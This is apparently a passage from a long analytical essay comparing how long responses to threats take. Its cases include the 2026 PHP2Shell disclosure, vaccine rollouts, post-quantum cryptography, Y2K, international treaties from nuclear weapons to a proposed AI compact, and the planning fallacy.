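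On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw the same day. The foundation then made the repair its top priority. So AI helped end a delay of about two years by showing that the danger was real. The developers took another 71 days to publish the fixes, because the faulty pattern could occur in many parts of PHP and they had to repair every instance.

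The PHP developers spent part of that time preparing to deploy the fix. The PHP project publishes source code, which makers of operating systems such as Debian and Red Hat must package before most users can install it. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how the developers gave these distributors the fix early, under an agreement to keep it secret. The developers also worked with firewall companies, which could block the attack on websites that had not yet updated.

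The secrecy ended before the official fixes came out. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The next morning Chainguard, a software security company, released repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. The official fixes followed at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October, 23 hours after the leak.

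Many operators did not wait for them. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Banks in Japan also went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

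Operators who knew what their systems ran could update faster. The developer Eser Deniz had a list of which PHP version each server ran and secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*). Other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, according to InfoQ. Versions 8.1 and older received no official release with the repair, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. For three of these versions, the project published repairs only as source code, which users had to build into a working program themselves. Adrian Sanabria, who writes about computer security, pointed out that PHP also runs inside old home routers and storage devices, though these are less urgent if strangers can't reach them over the internet.

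The feared wave of break-ins did not come in the first days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by the morning of 26 October a research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. The only confirmed successes were against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) also found no mass exploitation, because no public attack worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. Trail of Bits, a security company, said it had a reliable one but had not released it.

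Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the lack of break-ins to both early fixes for large web hosts and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. We can't tell from the lack of break-ins which mattered more, or whether closing websites helped. The operators who closed their websites on 21 October couldn't have known how hard the attack would be.

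Updating once was also not enough. Two days after the October fixes, the project disclosed a related but less serious flaw, and it was preparing a release to repair it on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Later that month, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* described a way to attack servers by much the same route.

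### COVID-19 vaccines in rich and poor countries

A COVID-19 vaccine, unlike a software fix, has to be made one dose at a time. On 8 December 2020, Britain gave the first non-trial dose of a vaccine that had passed Phase 3. The table shows the approximate share of people in each World Bank income group who had received at least one dose, according to the research site Our World in Data.

| Date | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
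|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | 50% | 1% |
| 31 December 2021 | 75% | under 10% |
| 31 December 2022 | 80% | 25% |

In 2021 the main obstacle to vaccinating people in poor countries against Covid-19 was a shortage of doses. Rich countries had signed contracts for most of the early doses. India, which made much of the vaccine intended for poor countries, stopped most exports that spring to vaccinate its own people. COVAX, an international programme to share vaccines, had planned to deliver about two billion doses by the end of the year but delivered fewer than half of them.

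By early 2022 there were plenty of COVID-19 vaccine doses, but health services often lacked the staff, refrigerators and transport to use them. Many donated doses also arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses, at a time when only a small minority of Nigerians had been able to get vaccinated. A country that receives a large delivery six weeks before it expires needs to have trained its vaccinators beforehand.

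Using a model of the epidemic, Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries if each country had vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021, as WHO had urged. The estimate depends on uncertain death counts, since many poor countries register few of their deaths.

Vaccinating the last part of the population was slow even where vaccines were free and plentiful. The United States gave half its people a first dose in about five and a half months. The next 20% took about six months more, and coverage had reached only about 81% when the government ended its public health emergency in May 2023. Some of the rest were small children, for whom regulators authorised a vaccine only in June 2022, but many were adults who did not trust the vaccine or did not think they needed it,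 and more factories would not have helped to reach them.

### Mpox vaccine in central Africa

Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, has infected people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since at least 1970. The American FDA approved a vaccine against both diseases in September 2019. The United States had paid for much of the vaccine's development as a defence against a smallpox attack, so it owned a stockpile when mpox spread around the world in 2022. American clinics had given more than a million doses by the end of that year.

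Congo had no mpox vaccine, even though it reported over 14,000 suspected cases in 2023. WHO declared an international emergency on 14 August 2024. The first 99,100 doses arrived in Kinshasa on 5 September. Health workers in the eastern city of Goma gave the first injections on 5 October, 52 days after the declaration and five years after the United States approved the vaccine.

Waiting for approvals caused part of the delay. Congo's regulator did not authorise the vaccine until June 2024, and international agencies that buy vaccines for poor countries normally wait for WHO's approval, which came only on 13 September 2024. Price was also an obstacle, because Congo spends roughly $20 per person on health care a year. The children's agency UNICEF later negotiated a price of up to $65 a dose, and the usual course is two doses.

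### Encryption that quantum computers can't break

Some protections take decades to replace because they are built into almost everything. Most secure connections on the internet have relied on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could solve these problems quickly if anyone built one large enough.

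The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers for replacement methods in 2016. Cryptographers then spent years trying to break the proposals, and NIST published the first three finished standards on 13 August 2024, 30 years after Shor's discovery. For most of those 30 years, no one was close to building a quantum computer that could break the existing methods, so only part of that time was a delay in the usual sense.

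In November 2024 NIST proposed discouraging the most common of the old methods after 2030 and forbidding them in its standards after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set similar dates in March 2025. By 2028 organisations should know what they need to replace. They should replace the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. In March 2026 Google set itself a deadline of 2029.

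One reason for the hurry is that the estimated size of the quantum computer needed for an attack keeps falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common type of key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million. Nobody had a machine of that size at the time.

An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reasoned that some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years replacing the encryption takes and *z* is how many years away such a computer is. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 15 years, the hospital finishes replacing its encryption in 2034 and the computer arrives in 2036. Although the hospital finishes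 two years before the computer arrives, anyone who copied the encrypted records sent between 2021 and 2034 can read them while they are still sensitive.

The first half of this change has been fast. By the end of 2025, about half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used a quantum-resistant method to agree on keys. A few companies make nearly all browsers, and they update them automatically. Progress is much slower on the digital signatures that prove who is at the other end of a connection, and on equipment that stays in use for decades, such as industrial controllers. The replacement of SHA-1, a method for checking that data has not changed, suggests how long the rest could take. Chinese cryptographers found a serious weakness in it in 2005, and NIST plans to finish retiring it at the end of 2030.

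### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem had a deadline that everyone knew. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s.

The year 2000 deadline concentrated the work of American federal agencies, which reported that 21% of their most important systems were ready in May 1997, 50% in August 1998 and 99.9% in mid-December 1999. The second half took about 16 months, with almost none of the long tail of unfixed systems seen with ordinary software fixes. This was partly because the agencies shortened the list from about 8,600 systems in late 1997 to about 6,400 in early 1999, removing some that they had decided to retire or no longer considered essential.

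Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued since about whether the effort to fix the Y2K bug was necessary. The consultancy Gartner had estimated its worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of this was wasted. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared far less than the United States or Britain, as had many small businesses and schools, yet they also had few serious failures. He thought organisations could have repaired many minor systems after they failed.

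Engineers who did the work, such as the British software expert Martyn Thomas, reply that they fixed many faults that would have caused serious trouble. Late starters also benefited from other people's repairs. A small firm in Milan that ran recent American software received a version its maker had already corrected, so its good fortune is weak evidence of how a large bank with millions of lines of its own code would have fared.

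Some of the remaining faults did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000 and wrongly classed more than 150 of them as being at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff took months to notice. Repairing systems after they fail works for a till that stops, but not for a program that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Quiggin's case is therefore strongest for minor systems whose failures are obvious. His case is hard to test for large systems, because no major bank or power company left its systems unrepaired.

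## Reaching international agreements

A government can give orders only to people and companies in its own country. If a threat crosses borders, or if each government fears that its restraint would only help its rivals, an effective response may require an agreement between states. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so negotiators often have to persuade the governments that would give up the most.

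### From the first call to a measurable effect

A treaty has at least four important dates, though people often date it to a single year. The first is when someone publicly calls for an agreement. The second is when governments sign the text that negotiators have settled, which usually shows only that they intend to join. Most must then ratify the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and the third date is when enough have done so for it to enter into force. The fourth is when the treaty has a measurable effect, such as a fall in the production of a chemical, and only this date can mark an effective response.

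| Agreement | First call | Signature | Entry into force | Measurable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (use of poison gas) | February 1918 | June 1925 | February 1928 | Doubtful |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | Mid-1960s: fallout declines |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | April 1954 | September 1996 | Unfinished | After 1998: tests become rare |
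| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | Disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | Doubtful before 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | July 2023: last declared stocks destroyed |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1981 | September 1987 | January 1989 | By 1996: output of the main chemicals down about 85% |
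| Two conventions after Chernobyl | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 and February 1987 | Not shown |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1992 | December 1997 | March 1999 | By 2013: recorded casualties down by almost two thirds |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2012 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | November 2020 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Manchester Compact on AI | September 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Unfinished | Unfinished |

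The signed agreements took a median of about seven years from first call to signature. The median rises to about nine years when the three unsigned agreements are included using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive. The true figure is probably higher, because most calls that came to nothing have been forgotten and so aren't counted.

An agreement can have an effect before it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Yet from 1999 to 2024, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

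### Nuclear weapons

Governments accepted the danger of atomic weapons within months. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. That November the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission on the subject in its first resolution.

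Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented a plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. It could inspect any country, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban and destroy their bombs and discuss controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

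Each proposal would have left one side vulnerable. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version.

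The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. If the aim was to prevent a second nuclear power, the world had four years and one month to respond.

Later treaties required less of the countries that signed them. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, and one of the crew later died. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to all testing. Negotiators then argued for years over how many inspections they needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed to ban tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, and finished the treaty in under two weeks. Each side could detect the banned tests from a distance, so no country had to admit inspectors.

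Testing had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air, and the level began to fall soon after the treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the three signatories moved their tests underground.

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement to stop more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five states that had already tested a weapon may keep theirs but must negotiate towards disarmament.

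President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American and Soviet pressure on allies, along with promises to defend them, may explain the low number as much as the treaty does. The treaty looks much less successful if judged by the number of warheads in the world, which rose from about 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

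### Chemical and biological weapons

The German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, so it could argue that it had not broken the 1899 declaration, which covered only shells. In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross publicly appealed to governments to give up gas.

The ban came out of a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The United States proposed to forbid exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them vulnerable to those that had one, so the delegates agreed to ban the use of gas in war instead. They added bacteriological weapons to the ban at Poland's suggestion.

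The Geneva Protocol let governments keep making gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. The main powers in Europe held large stocks throughout the Second World War but did not use them in battle against each other. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them at least as much as the protocol did. The United States, which had proposed the original export ban, did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

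In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because agreement on them looked easier than on chemical weapons. President Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in November 1969, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans possession as well as use but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

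Negotiators needed almost 21 more years to ban the possession of chemical weapons. Factories use many of the same ingredients to make pesticides, plastics and ink, so inspectors have to visit ordinary businesses. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, including one that killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in a single day, showed that a ban was needed. In 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to short-notice inspections, which removed one of the main obstacles.

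The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors. On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared, 108 years after the gas attack at Ypres and 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The system depends on honest declarations. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, but its air force used sarin again in 2017.

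### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Because the reaction does not use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

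The American ban on CFC sprays cut consumption for a while, but other uses grew. The UN Environment Programme opened treaty talks in 1981, which led to the Vienna Convention in 1985. The convention committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFC production.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors.

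In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That would not have saved the ozone layer, but the protocol was easy to strengthen. Members can vote to cut a listed chemical faster, and the vote binds all of them without each having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop, and a fund paid their extra costs. The protocol also made it costly to stay out, by restricting trade with non-members.

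World production of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 160,000 in 1996, but the gases already released last for decades. In 2022, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The world signed the agreement 13 years after the hypothesis and ended most production after 22 years. If the projection is right, undoing the damage will have taken about 92 years.

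Scientists can check compliance by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 one team reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 the emissions had dropped again.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

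On 21 May the IAEA's governing board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The first treaty requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across its borders. It entered into force after only a month and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The second treaty, on emergency assistance, entered into force in February 1987.

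The drafters of the two treaties could draw on substantial earlier work. A group of experts had recommended closer cooperation in June 1982, and the IAEA then issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) already covered what a country should report when radioactive material crosses a border. The treaties took more than four years, counting from the 1982 meeting. The agency had both Soviet and Western members, so countries did not have to negotiate over who would host the talks.

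It helped that neither treaty required anyone to make a reactor safer. Governments did not sign a treaty on running nuclear plants safely until September 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident.

Some governments complained in 1986 that the duty to report was too weak. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied being the source and sent no notification. The treaty may not have required one, since the levels abroad were harmless, but the episode shows how much the treaty leaves to the judgement of the country responsible.

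### The landmine ban

Six campaigning organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments first took up the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they tightened the treaty's rules on mines but could not agree on a ban.

On 5 October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The talks were for countries that already wanted a ban. At the final conference, in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and for a long transition, and it withdrew when the others refused. In December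 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed the treaty.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the treaty. Even so, its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left by war fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013. The treaty contributed to that fall, but so did the clearance of old minefields and the end of several wars. Casualties have risen since then, largely because of improvised mines and the wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar.

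The treaty eventually lost some members because Russia had not joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland feared a Russian attack and wanted mines for their borders, so they left between December 2025 and February 2026.

### Five conditions for a treaty after a warning shot

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger obvious without itself being a global catastrophe. A comparative study of such events, covering Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, finds that five conditions make them more likely to produce international agreements: the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, someone has a workable solution ready, and there is already an institution with technical knowledge and the standing to bring governments together.

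Chernobyl met all five conditions, but the earlier accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not. A reactor there partly melted down on 28 March 1979 and about 140,000 people fled, but very little radiation escaped and it did no harm abroad. The United States could fix the faults in its own rules. In December 1979, American power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators set up a similar one. Foreign governments studied the Three Mile Island accident but did not seek a treaty.

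The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding rule on the design and upgrading of reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force. Most of the harm was in Japan, and there was less left to agree on than in 1986 because the treaties on notification, assistance and safety already existed.

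The study derives its conditions from a few famous cases and then uses them to explain those same cases. Suppose we compare two events that led quickly to treaties, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, with two that did not, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. If a coin toss decided whether an irrelevant condition was present in each case, that condition would have a one in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. Among 20 such conditions, there would be a 72% chance of at least one perfect match (1 − (15/16)²⁰). The study describes its conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

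The ozone case also fits less well than it first appears. The study credits the chemical company DuPont with having profitable substitutes for CFCs ready. But DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, and in 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market. Governments therefore signed the treaty in Montreal before the substitutes were ready, and the treaty helped bring them about. The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was also still in dispute at the signing. Aircraft measurements that strongly implicated chlorine came out two weeks later.

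Landmines are a better test because the study did not use them. The cause was clear and a ban was easy to write, but mines mostly kill people in the country where they are laid, the major powers disagreed, and the standing forum had just failed to agree. The campaign still got its treaty in 14 months. Aligned interests and a standing institution may therefore matter most when an agreement needs every major power. Governments also sometimes act before a disaster, as they did with the treaties on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967.

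The standing institution is the best supported of the five conditions, because the dates of the IAEA's earlier work show how that work saved time. But an institution is not enough, since WHO existed in 2020 and COVID-19 still did enormous harm in almost every country.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed the subject since 2014. In 1995, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made them a regular weapon.

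António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules on AI weapons by 2026. In October 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). A Peruvian ambassador suggested 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

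The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority then made one concession after another, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the official outcome matches this account.

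Experts now have until the end of 2028 to write a text on autonomous weapons, and governments will decide only then whether it should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". But Brazil's ambassador told reporters that "diplomats are very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

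A consensus rule makes failure likely even when nearly everyone agrees. If each of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be only about 28% (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, governments follow their allies, so the odds depend mostly on a few powerful governments.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, as Axworthy did with the landmine ban. They would get it sooner, but without the countries that are building most of the weapons. The landmine ban did much good even without the main producers, because many of the countries with the worst minefields joined it. Armies also had other ways to do most of what mines did. They may find it harder to give up autonomous weapons, especially when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its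 pilot.

### The pandemic agreement

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. WHO's members agreed to negotiate one in December 2021 and adopted the text on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but no country can sign it until the members agree on an annex covering the hardest question, which they postponed.

The annex is meant to set up a system for sharing pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them. Countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data. In return, manufacturers that use the system would aim to make 20% of their pandemic products available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries want firm guarantees because they have supplied samples in the past and then waited for vaccines. Richer countries with large drug industries worry that too many obligations would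 discourage companies from taking part.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). That September they were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should include. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefit-sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

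If the assembly adopts the annex then, governments will be able to start signing the agreement, more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. It will enter into force only after 60 governments have ratified it. The United States left the talks in January 2025. The delay can cause harm. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, for example, laboratories held samples from survivors that they could not send abroad because agreements were not in place.

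WHO's members finished a smaller task sooner when they amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, partly to add a higher level of alert for pandemics. The changes took effect in September 2025. Such amendments bind every member that does not opt out in time, so these changes did not need approval from dozens of parliaments first.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use the position to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an impartial mediator, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact.

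*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham says this is urgent because AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

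An agreement by the end of 2027 would come at most 15 months after Burnham's first call, about as fast as the landmine ban. A joint statement of principles is feasible in that time, since G20 leaders issue one at most of their summits. But these statements have no legal force, and the November announcement includes no way to enforce the guardrails.

The plan meets few of the five conditions. AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, which has decades of technical work behind it and members from rival blocs, and the G20 has no permanent staff. Britain has offered to help other countries through its AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A technical solution is not ready either. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work on more powerful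 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Companies in those two countries make most of the leading models, so an agreement without them would leave out most of the developers it is meant to restrain. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, the British law may have to wait.

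## Why plans allow too little time

Plans for a new threat often allow less time than similar responses have taken. The error comes partly from the dates planners choose and partly from how people think about any future task.

### Five errors in planning

Planners often count the response time from the day they hear of a threat. The Trump administration received its first formal notice of the COVID-19 outbreak on 3 January 2020 and took 70 days to treat the virus as a deadly danger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). If the first person caught the virus on 18 November, it had already been spreading for 46 days by then, so counting from the notice leaves out about 40% of the 116-day delay.

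Plans also allow too little time because they count only the time until an announcement or a law and leave out the time needed to carry it out. In 2010 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to set up a national system for tracking health emergencies. By January 2022 the department had not begun it, according to Government Accountability Office findings reported by the Associated Press (2022).

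The fastest past case is often the best known, so planners may take it as typical. Suppose the median response of some kind takes two years, and the durations vary as widely as the lognormal delays described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1. The fastest of ten such responses will typically take between five and six months by chance alone. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, but Ervebo took 14 years from the monkey results to approval, and HIV still has no vaccine.

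Many plans assume that every stage will go as planned, but the more stages a plan has, the more likely it is that at least one will run late. In February 2020, American COVID-19 testing depended on the CDC's kits, and when one component of the kits failed, most laboratories had no authorised substitute.

Finally, planners assume the threat will not change. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021. Manufacturers designed boosters against its first version, but in June 2022 the FDA told them to target two newer versions that were replacing it. The FDA authorised those boosters on 31 August, 280 days after the South African report. By December, even newer variants were causing most American infections, though the boosters still helped to prevent severe illness.

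### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after years of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often make the same error even when they will be penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky thought planners look closely at the parts of the task in front of them and neglect how long similar tasks took. Planners who add a margin for delays rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their first estimate.

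Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured this error by asking 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. The students also predicted the date if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. On average, they took 55.5 days to hand it in.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
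|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The average of 55.5 days leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer. The predictions were still informative, because students who named later dates generally finished later. Someone who knew the usual error could have multiplied each best guess by about 1.6 and been right on average.

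In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past assignments. The students were 84% sure of their dates on average, but only 44% met them. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the prediction, the bias toward early dates disappeared. People who predicted when someone else would finish overestimated how long the work would take.

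Deadlines affected when the students finished more than when they expected to finish. In one experiment, students whose assignments were due in about 13 days expected to finish in six but took 11, and four fifths met the deadline. The year 2000 problem also had a fixed deadline, which most new threats lack.

### Large projects

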